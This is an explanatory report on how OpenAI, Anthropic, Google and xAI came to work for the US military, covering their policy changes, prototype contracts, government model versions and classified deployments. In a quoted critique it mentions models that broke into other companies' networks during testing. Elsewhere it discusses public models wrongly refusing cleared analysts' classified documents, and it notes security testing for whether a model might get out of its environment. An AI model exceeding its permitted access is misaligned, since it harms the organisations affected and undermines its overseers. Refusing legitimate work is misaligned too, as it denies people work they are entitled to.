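# Frontier AI companies in US defense and classified work since 2024

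## How frontier AI companies came to work for the US military

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. RAND, a US research institute, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. Four such companies held contracts in July 2025 to build prototypes for the US Department of Defense: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The department is also known as the Pentagon, and the Trump administration calls it the Department of War.

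Some of these contracts would have been hard to reconcile with the companies' own published rules eighteen months earlier. OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024, and Google was still keeping a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. By May 2026, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which hold secret information and have no connection to the public internet. Anthropic, whose Claude was already in use on those networks, was not among the companies in the agreements after a dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

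### Weights, classification and impact levels

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND describes the weights as encoding the model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that trained it. Most customers of the four companies never receive a copy; they send questions over the internet to a data centre, which sends back answers. Customers on a network with no internet connection can't do this, so somebody has to put the weights on computers inside that network. This is one reason why cloud companies and established defence contractors appear in so many of the early agreements.

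The US classifies information at three levels, based on the damage to national security that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Under the executive order that the Information Security Oversight Office publishes, information is Confidential if a leak would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage.

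For cloud computing the Pentagon uses a separate scale of impact levels, which takes in unclassified data as well. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Pentagon's information technology agency, has four of them:

- Level 2 is for public data and unclassified data of low sensitivity. Users reach it over the ordinary internet.
- Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect or permits them to. It can include data in direct support of military operations.
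- Level 5 is for controlled information that needs more protection than level 4 gives, and for unclassified national security systems.
- Level 6 is for classified information up to Secret. Users reach it through private connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, or through other approved circuits.

At level 6 the provider must keep the whole infrastructure separate from its other systems, although DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial service. Approval covers a particular service, not the company that sells it. A firm that runs its software on another firm's approved cloud is covered by the approval for the underlying machines, but it still needs approval for the software.

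The guide goes no higher than Secret, but officials also use the term "Impact Level 7". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

### Google's pledge of 2018

The best-known limit on military AI work came out of a dispute between Google and its staff. Google had developed AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018. Google did not renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles.

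In those principles, Google listed four kinds of application it would not design or deploy. The first was technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The others were weapons or anything else whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

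But in the same text Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

### OpenAI drops "military and warfare", January 2024

OpenAI's rule was broader. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the deletion, which OpenAI had not announced. The company described the rewritten page as clearer and more readable. It is unclear how far OpenAI ever enforced the ban. In 2023 it declined to say whether it would, and custom chatbots on its platform suggested that military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

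The new wording prohibits using the service to harm oneself or others, and lists developing or using weapons as an example. An OpenAI spokesperson, Niko Felix, said that this applied to the military as it did to anyone else, but would not say whether it ruled out all military use. On its face it does not, because a soldier who summarises reports or a programmer who secures a defence network harms nobody, and OpenAI had removed the wording that excluded both.

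OpenAI explained the change a few days later. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. In a statement printed by Verdict, it said it was unclear whether the old rule, which used the word "military", allowed such work. That is a fair reason to amend the rule but a weaker one to delete it, since an exception for cyber defence would have removed the doubt.

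Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that OpenAI's emphasis had moved from safety to legal compliance, and much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University whom The Intercept also consulted, expected the narrower word "weapons" to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in a strict sense.

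OpenAI's models then reached classified systems through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Top Secret government cloud in May 2024. In August it agreed with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to offer the models to military and intelligence agencies alongside Palantir's targeting and analysis tools. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agencies had yet to buy them.

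### Anthropic's exceptions and the Palantir arrangement, 2024

Anthropic kept its general rules but added exceptions to them. In June 2024, it announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that its contracts with selected agencies could allow legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, detect covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and provide early warning of military activity. All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at the second of Anthropic's safety levels. Two Claude models went on sale at the same time in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence agencies and in Amazon's government cloud.

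OpenAI loosened a rule for all its users at once, whereas Anthropic kept the power to decide which agency could do what. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a later version of Anthropic's policy, explicitly allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, the independent and democratic oversight of the agency, and its willingness to keep talking to the company. The remaining restrictions include one on domestic surveillance, which the 2024 announcement did not mention.

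On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defence agencies would get the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI platform, on Amazon's cloud. The uses listed in the press release included processing large amounts of complex data rapidly, reviewing documents, and helping officials make quick decisions while leaving those decisions to them (TechPowerUp, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, 2024). The Palantir system was approved at level 6, so Claude could work on Secret material (Axios, *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*, 2024). Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic.

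Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). But Microsoft's Top Secret deployment of GPT-4 came six months before the Palantir announcement. The claim therefore seems to hold only if that deployment counts as Microsoft's and not OpenAI's, though Anthropic relied on partners too.

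### OpenAI and Anduril, December 2024

On 24 October 2024, the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) published its own position the same day. OpenAI's policies still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Within those limits, it would consider national security work case by case, under a formal process led by its policy and national security teams. The possible uses it listed were scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising, and studying and reducing civilian harm.

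On 4 December 2024, Anduril, a defence technology company that makes weapons, announced that it would work with OpenAI on defences against drones. According to the release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. The models were meant to combine time-sensitive data, reduce the workload of human operators, and improve the ability of air defences to detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal threats in real time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's most significant push yet into defence.

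OpenAI did not have to change its policy for this project. The earlier ban on "military and warfare" would plainly have excluded it, but the ban on developing weapons does so only if software that helps an air defence system respond to a target counts as part of the weapon. OpenAI evidently thought it did not. Suchman had described almost exactly this gap eleven months earlier.

OpenAI went further in its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, which do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or uses related to targeting. The company refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and the evasion of law or oversight, but it does not list the development of weapons as such among these refusals.

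### Google removes its pledge, February 2025

By April 2024, Google's principles page carried a warning that its list of four kinds of applications the company would not pursue "may evolve". On 4 February 2025, in *Responsible AI*, Google dropped the list and replaced its principles with three broad commitments, to bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress.

Google dropped its list of four exclusions, but two of them survive in a looser form. The company still undertakes to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. It did not replace the explicit exclusions of weapons and of surveillance that breaches international norms, and now judges work of either kind by a general test that it applies itself. Some critics described the loss as total, including the digital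 rights group EFF, which wrote that the four exclusions were gone. That is true of the list but slightly overstates the change in its contents.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' reading

Rivalry with China is a theme in most of the justifications, though some don't name the country. In its release, Anduril described an accelerating race between the United States and China and said America would lose its edge if it ceded ground. Google referred only to a global competition for AI leadership in a complex geopolitical landscape. In a newspaper article that July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had presented a starker choice between "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI and called control of the technology the urgent question of the time (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*).

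The companies then argue that democracies need the best models for their own defence. Amodei attaches "existential importance" to this and wants AI to help America and other democracies prevail over autocratic rivals. OpenAI adds in its 2026 principles that a government can hardly regulate a technology it neither has nor understands. It also concedes there that powerful AI in any government's hands risks concentrating power, which goes well beyond what it acknowledged in 2024.

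OpenAI also wanted a say in how AI is used in national security. In October 2024 it spoke of taking the lead, with the US government, in setting norms for safe use in this area. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) was less ambitious, stating that companies should help inform such decisions and not make them alone. Of all the reasons, this is the easiest for an outsider to test, because influence over use should be visible in the contracts.

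Critics see money and politics as motives. The Intercept called Pentagon work "extremely lucrative" when it reported OpenAI's change in 2024. Its 2026 article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described OpenAI and Google as eager for a share of a defence budget of nearly a trillion dollars. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google changed its principles only weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Axios's report on the Anthropic arrangement mentioned that a co-founder of Palantir was a prominent Trump supporter.

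The dates make it less likely that the companies were generally seeking political favour. OpenAI rewrote its policy in January 2024 and Anthropic had its exceptions by June, when Biden was president and the election was months away. Google's timing fits that motive better, but Google was the last of the three to move, and competition with the other two would explain its timing equally well. Revenue is harder to rule out as a motive, and a company can want the business while also believing what it writes about China. Revenue is also harder to measure. The July 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million each, but the Pentagon did not disclose how much, if anything, it was paying under the May 2026 agreements.

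The Pentagon named seven companies on 1 May 2026 and added Oracle a few hours later. Some of the eight were still settling the details of their contracts.

| Date | Company | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Amazon Web Services government marketplaces |
| August 2024 | Microsoft, with OpenAI's models | Palantir |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic | Palantir and Amazon Web Services |
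| 4 December 2024 | OpenAI | Anduril |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Pentagon prototype contracts |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI | Pentagon classified networks |
| 1 May 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX | Pentagon classified networks |

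## The prototype contracts signed in 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed contracts with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025. All are other transaction agreements, a contract form for prototypes that is not subject to the normal federal purchasing rules. The form affects how the companies get paid, how much Congress hears about the work, and whether a company that finishes a prototype has to compete again for any larger job that follows.

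### How an other transaction agreement works

Federal agencies normally have to buy on the standard terms of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An other transaction agreement lets the two sides negotiate their own terms from a "blank sheet of paper", as GAO, the audit office of Congress, puts it in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for research at DARPA, and later extended them to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. This freedom may attract companies that otherwise avoid defence work because of its intellectual property rules, its slow awards and the special accounting system it requires.

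Officials must still obey the laws on procurement integrity and public money, and companies can challenge some awards in court, according to *Other Transactions*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers.

The governing statute is the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It gives the power to award prototype agreements to the directors of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, the secretaries of the military departments, and any other official the Secretary of Defense designates. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the four awards of 2025 and said in its announcement that it had used its own authority (CDAO, 2025).

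"Prototype" has a much broader meaning here than in everyday speech. It includes a proof of concept, a new business process, a pilot or novel application of commercial technology for defence purposes, agile software development, and a demonstration that something is useful in operations. A company therefore doesn't have to build anything new, and giving staff an existing chatbot to see whether it helps them could qualify. In October 2025, US Cyber Command used a prototype agreement to buy what HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, lists as "AI platform training" from OpenAI.

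The project must also meet one of four conditions:

- A "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the form.

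A nontraditional contractor is one that has gone at least a year without doing Pentagon work subject to the full federal Cost Accounting Standards. Contractors of any size can qualify, and GAO counts Microsoft among them. The database entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all show significant nontraditional participation.

Approval gets harder as the expected cost rises. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find it essential to critical national security objectives, and the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of Congress 30 days in advance. The four awards, at $200 million each, were too small to require this notice, though a single $800 million agreement would have required it.

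### Payment and the route to production

The parties can choose a fixed price, payment based on what the company spends, payment at agreed milestones, or a mixture. With milestones, they agree in advance what the company must deliver at each stage and how much it will receive. The Pentagon's notices describe all four awards as "fixed amount" agreements. The Department of Defense (2017), in its guide to the form, defined this as a prototype project for an agreed total price, with payments that do not depend on the company's cost records.

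A fixed price probably suits AI companies well, because much of their spending goes on training general models that they sell to everyone, and nobody has to work out which share of a training run the Pentagon should pay for. But the Pentagon learns less about what the work actually costs. Officials told GAO that they often return to standard contracts for production partly for this reason, to reduce the risk of overpaying. The Pentagon planned to make that switch for ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined.

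Agreements that provide for payments above $5 million must normally allow the head of GAO to examine the company's records. But a company is exempt if it signed no other agreement in the preceding year that gave the government audit access, and the Pentagon can waive the requirement if it tells Congress why.

For a supplier, the most valuable feature of these contracts is the route to production. If the Pentagon selected the company through a competition and the company completed the prototype successfully, the Pentagon may give it a follow-on contract without another competition. The Pentagon itself decides whether the prototype succeeded, and the follow-on can cover producing it, sustaining it or otherwise using the results. Above $100 million, a senior official must certify that using the authority is essential to critical national security objectives and notify the defence committees,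 though only at the time of the award.

The reasoning is that companies have already competed, and a second competition would delay a product that works. However, the first competition is for a fairly small trial, and the award that follows may be many times larger. The Army, for example, gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset. After problems with both hardware and software, the Army scaled the programme back and planned a new competition.

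The Pentagon's commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in the 2016 financial year to over $18 billion in 2024, of which more than $16 billion went to prototypes. The department can't show how often prototypes lead to further contracts. It counts the production agreements that follow, but GAO found that it does not systematically track standard contracts that grow out of prototypes. Even so, in March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this type of agreement the default for the Pentagon's software programmes, and in April President Trump ordered the department to prefer it more generally.

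### Four nearly identical awards

OpenAI's agreement came first, with a notice in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). That week, a Pentagon AI official told Breaking Defense (2025) that partnerships with more frontier companies would follow within weeks. Notices for the other three awards appeared in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). One of them names AIQ Phase LLC instead of xAI, but the Pentagon's AI office announced xAI's award on the same day, so AIQ Phase is evidently xAI's contracting entity.

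| Company | Legal recipient | Agreement number | Notice | Ceiling | Obligated at award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
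| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |

An agreement's ceiling is the most it may pay, and the obligated amount is the money the Pentagon has committed. The four companies' agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, of which just under $8 million, or about 1%, was obligated. The $1,999,998 figure could reflect three equal payments of $666,666, but the notices contain no payment schedule.

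The notices also describe the work in almost the same words, as prototypes of frontier AI for critical national security challenges in "warfighting and enterprise domains". Four awards with the same ceiling and starting sum look more like a decision to try all the leading suppliers than the result of a contest. HigherGov lists the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements as competed, yet gives the number of bidders as "not applicable". Whether they were competed could matter later, because production contracts can be awarded without further competition only if the original selection was competitive.

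In public, the companies stressed the milder uses. OpenAI wrote about health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence, but did not mention warfighting. Google offered computing infrastructure, including systems cut off from the internet, and Anthropic promised to work with Pentagon teams to adapt its models' outputs to the department's data, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. The AI office emphasised "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision.

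### What the companies agreed to do

The contract papers give a fuller picture. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted, covering the four agreements and later amendments. Together with the companies' own announcements, they show five kinds of work:

- **Finding uses.** OpenAI's task, in its own description, was to help the Pentagon identify where frontier AI could change its operations, and then to prototype it.
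- **Hands-on prototyping.** All four companies refine their models repeatedly on real problems, in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.
- **Information sharing.** The companies and the Pentagon brief each other, in both classified and unclassified settings.
- **Teaching and tabletop exercises.** Company engineers and policy experts play through simulated situations with officials. Google also leads seminars on the responsible use of AI.
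- **Risk forecasting.** The companies predict what dangers the next models might bring, and take part in exercises to think up possible threats.

The Pentagon and the companies exchange much more information than a software sale requires. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on its missions and on threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies report on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and comment on the Pentagon's own AI strategies. Google also briefs officials on how adversaries use AI.

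OpenAI had said in 2024 that it wanted to help set norms for AI in national security, and these clauses let all four companies advise the Pentagon, which can ignore their feedback. But the companies also sell AI to the Pentagon. A company that comments on the Pentagon's adoption strategy and sees its plans can influence future demand and prepare for it before competitors outside the arrangement know about it.

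Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI and armed conflict, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first to set out the extent of this collaboration explicitly. She also sees a contradiction between the companies' public red lines on autonomous weapons and their agreement to work on "autonomous systems". Whether the two conflict depends on the systems, since the phrase could cover a weapon that selects its own targets, but also a supply drone or a program that patches software. The details are redacted, so the phrase is a reason to ask for the task descriptions but not yet evidence that the companies broke a promise.

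### Companies that forecast the risks of their own products

According to the contracts, the Pentagon wants forecasts from frontier companies because these companies have advanced methods of forecasting risk and a clear view of the next wave of developments. The forecasts are meant to help the Pentagon understand the risks of upcoming models, avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the dangers.

Heidy Khlaaf rejects this. She criticised OpenAI's policy change in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that letting them make life-and-death decisions subverts democratic processes. In her view, their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies' interests, such as an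 AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and doubted that such companies were fit to help build safeguards. She would rely on independent assessment instead.

The Pentagon has a strong case for asking companies what their unreleased models can do, because the companies know months before anyone else and a military that didn't ask would be less prepared. But judging how dangerous those capabilities are is a separate task, which outside experts could do if the companies gave them access.

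Khlaaf's objection also applies more to some forecasts than to others. A company gains little by warning that its next model will be unreliable, but it may gain a lot by warning that China's will be powerful, because the natural response is to buy more AI. Asking four rivals instead of one helps a little, since each has a motive to point out the others' defects, but it doesn't help where all four share an interest.

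Much therefore depends on whether the Pentagon checks the forecasts against its own tests. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth what internal testing the department does to compare models from different providers. She also complained that the department had given Congress no meaningful details of its safeguards.

### OpenAI's agreement in detail

OpenAI's agreement, HQ0883-25-9-0012, has the fullest public record. It began on 16 June 2025. The Pentagon's notice gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, while HigherGov lists an original end date of 15 June 2026 and an extension to 15 June 2027, for a total of two years. From the outset, Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years.

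As of its last update on 31 March 2026, the OpenAI record showed an obligated amount of $1,999,999, one dollar more than nine months earlier. The database also lists $1,999,999, not $200 million, as the agreement's potential value. The $200 million is probably the limit the Pentagon may reach by ordering more work, and the smaller sum is probably the price of the work it had ordered by then.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, numbered P00003, and a form dated 6 February 2026 on which OpenAI accepted a version with that number. The exact terms are uncertain, because OpenAI and the Pentagon say the text released to The Intercept, which includes a disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates", was only a draft.

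Another amendment, dated 27 February, allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's services across its classified networks. It also provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside military organisations and included a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not yet include those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the comparison is weak.

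The Pentagon put OpenAI's models on classified networks by amending a prototype agreement, without first declaring the prototype a success and awarding a production contract. The definition of "prototype" is so broad that the Pentagon can bring models close to everyday use before the rules on follow-on production apply. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also arose over such an amendment.

The public record shows no significant payment for the extension to classified networks, although its last modification came a month after the extension. Either the Pentagon was paying in some other way, or it had not yet committed the money, or the record was incomplete. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson pointed out that the little-known training agreement with Cyber Command had paid OpenAI more than the famous prototype contract. Cyber Command had committed the training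 agreement's full value of $3.5 million.

### The money compared with OpenAI's revenue

The $200 million ceiling averages $100 million a year over two years. That was 1% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at signing, which BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* put at $10 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The yearly ceiling is about 0.2% of that, or less than one day's revenue. The Pentagon had committed roughly $2 million by March 2026, which is 0.004% of the $50 billion.

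OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have taken on this work mainly for the income from this agreement. Money could still be a motive, because the agreement may be worth more to the company than the payments counted in its ceiling. OpenAI could get production work without a new competition, and Microsoft's headset shows how large such work can become. The company also learns about the Pentagon's plans and gains experience it can use to win other government customers.

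The yearly ceiling as a share of revenue also differs between companies. Poulson cites a March 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion. For Anthropic, that share therefore fell from about 1% to about 0.5%. Poulson infers from this growth that the dispute with the Pentagon had not hurt the company financially. The figure dates from only a few weeks after the break, which is too early to show whether other customers would leave, but it suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract.

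## Government versions of the models and their route onto classified networks

All four companies sell the government versions of their products under separate names: Claude Gov, ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT Mil, Gemini for Government, and Grok for Government. To adapt a product for government, a company can train the model further, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. It can also keep the weights and change the filters and instructions around them, or run the same model in a different data centre on different terms. The product names don't indicate which of these a company has done, and the announcements often don't either.

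### Claude Gov

Anthropic has been the most open about changing the model itself. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced Claude Gov in June 2025 as a custom set of models that agencies were already using. Only people who work in classified environments have access. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), a person familiar with the product said it could operate in Top Secret environments.

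Anthropic said the models "refuse less" when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better.

AI companies train their models to decline certain requests, and a public model may refuse to process a document marked Secret as if it were a leak. For an analyst with a clearance, that refusal is a fault, and removing it harms nobody. But training a model to refuse less in one area can also make it refuse less in others, where refusing was right. Anthropic said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. The company did not say in the announcement which models it had started from, how it had changed them, how far refusals fell or what it charges.

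### ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT Mil

ChatGPT Gov differed from the public product mainly in where it ran. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), an agency could install it in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud and manage security there itself. It used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, under the same usage policies as OpenAI's other services. OpenAI expected this arrangement to speed up agencies' approval of its tools for sensitive data, and was considering extending ChatGPT Gov to Azure's classified regions. OpenAI has since added a second host, Amazon's government cloud, where agencies can use its models and its programming agent, Codex, for data up to impact level 5.

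The military successor is ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI announced it on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), without using that name, and the Pentagon launched it on 31 August. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a defence official said that engineers had built it to be separate from the commercial model. This could mean different weights, or the same weights on separate computers. The official's reason was that controlled information cannot go onto a commercial model, and separate computers would be enough to solve that problem.

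The terms also changed. OpenAI did not mention its usage policies in the February announcement, but wrote that the safeguards in the models and the platform support "all lawful uses". It promised not to train its "public or commercial models" on the Pentagon's data. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a broader promise not to train OpenAI's models on the data at all. OpenAI's wording would allow it to train a model on that data if only the government used the model, though nothing in the announcement suggests that it does so.

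### Gemini for Government and Grok for Government

Google's product is a bundle of tools around its ordinary models. *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025) lists enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM, ready-made agents and a way for staff to build their own. Google did not announce a specially trained Gemini. Agencies can, however, tune the models by training them further on their own material, or "ground" them by tying their answers to chosen documents. An agency could therefore end up with a model that differs from the public one in ways Google has not described.

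xAI promised more. In July 2025 xAI (2025) offered certain customers custom models for national security and critical science. In December, in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), it announced "government-optimized foundation models" for classified operational work. It did not say what it had optimised, or whether the models refuse less. The version for unclassified military work carries the name Starshield AI. The Department of War lists its features as several levels of reasoning, lasting project workspaces and reusable "playbooks" that store an organisation's knowledge, none of which requires different weights.

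Google advertises that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search on the Pentagon's unclassified portal, and xAI advertises real-time data from the social network X for military users. A model on a network without an internet connection can use neither source unless someone regularly copies the data in. The unclassified and classified versions of a product may therefore perform quite differently even if their weights are identical.

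Civilian agencies have been charged very little for access. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year's access for $1 per agency in August 2025, as FedScoop reported, and GSA (2025), the government's purchasing agency, announced a price of $0.47 per agency for Google's bundle through 2026. OpenAI's next offer, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), dropped the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halved the charge for usage. This gives agencies a reason to limit their use of ChatGPT, because the bill now rises with use, whereas the $1 fee stayed the same however much their staff used it. These prices are a poor guide to the price of classified work, where hosting and security probably cost far more.

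### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon asked for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" in version P00003 of OpenAI's prototype agreement, which The Intercept published in September 2026. Anthropic's promise that Claude Gov would refuse less was limited to classified information. The phrase in the OpenAI document has no such limit, although the government redacted much of the text around it.

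OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to the clause. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had removed it from the final agreement. By this account, the Pentagon did ask for such a model, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI agreed.

There are reasons to doubt that the document was a draft. The Intercept had requested only executed contracts and explicitly excluded drafts, and none of the files it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the news outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Emil Michael, the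 Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

This evidence is not conclusive, because the lawyer may have relied on whatever file the Pentagon supplied, and a draft and a final text of the same amendment could well have the same number. The form OpenAI signed on 6 February therefore shows that it accepted some version of P00003, but not which one. OpenAI and the Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the signed text.

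Neither version of the contract would show how the models behave, because a company can train a model to refuse less without a clause that obliges it to, as Anthropic did. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI has said it does not supply "guardrails-off" models or models without safety training. But a model with safety training can still refuse very rarely. Figures on how often the government models refuse, and what they refuse, would be more informative.

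### The cloud host and the security approvals

A company that wants its model on a classified network usually starts by using another company's data centre. TechSpot reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computers that run the models, so the Pentagon can use existing secure clouds.

The host then needs approval for the AI service at each level of sensitivity. Microsoft gives the dates for OpenAI's models in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025). The service received approval for impact levels 4 and 5 in September 2024. It was authorized for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud in early 2025, under the intelligence agencies' rules, and DISA approved it for impact level 6 in early February. Palantir was one of the first users in both classified clouds.

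Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud at least seven months before this authorisation. But Palantir's platform with Claude already had level 6 approval when Microsoft's OpenAI service was not yet authorised for either classified cloud. This gives some support to Amodei's claim that Anthropic was first.

A former defence official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous" in an interview with Nextgov/FCW. Staff have to find enough computing power, keep track of users and what each may see, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might break into it or the model might get out. Work on ChatGPT Mil, which is for unclassified data, began in February 2026. In June OpenAI expected it to launch in early July, but it launched at the end of August.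 A model for Secret data has to meet stricter rules.

### Installation, access and updates

Staff then have to bring the weights into the separated data centre through a controlled transfer, because they cannot copy them over the internet as they could between ordinary data centres. They generally scan the files, move them across on approved media or through a one-way link, check that nothing has changed on the way, and load them onto machines with enough AI chips. The companies do not explain in their announcements who carries out these steps for frontier models, who holds the encryption keys, or whether the host's employees could copy the weights.

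Most users reach the model through a platform such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, and Claude reached classified users largely through Maven. The platform holds the data and the access rights. When an analyst asks a question, the platform finds the documents the analyst is allowed to see, sends them to the model with the question, and displays the answer. The model company thus depends on two other firms, one that runs the computers and one that decides what the model receives and what happens to its output.

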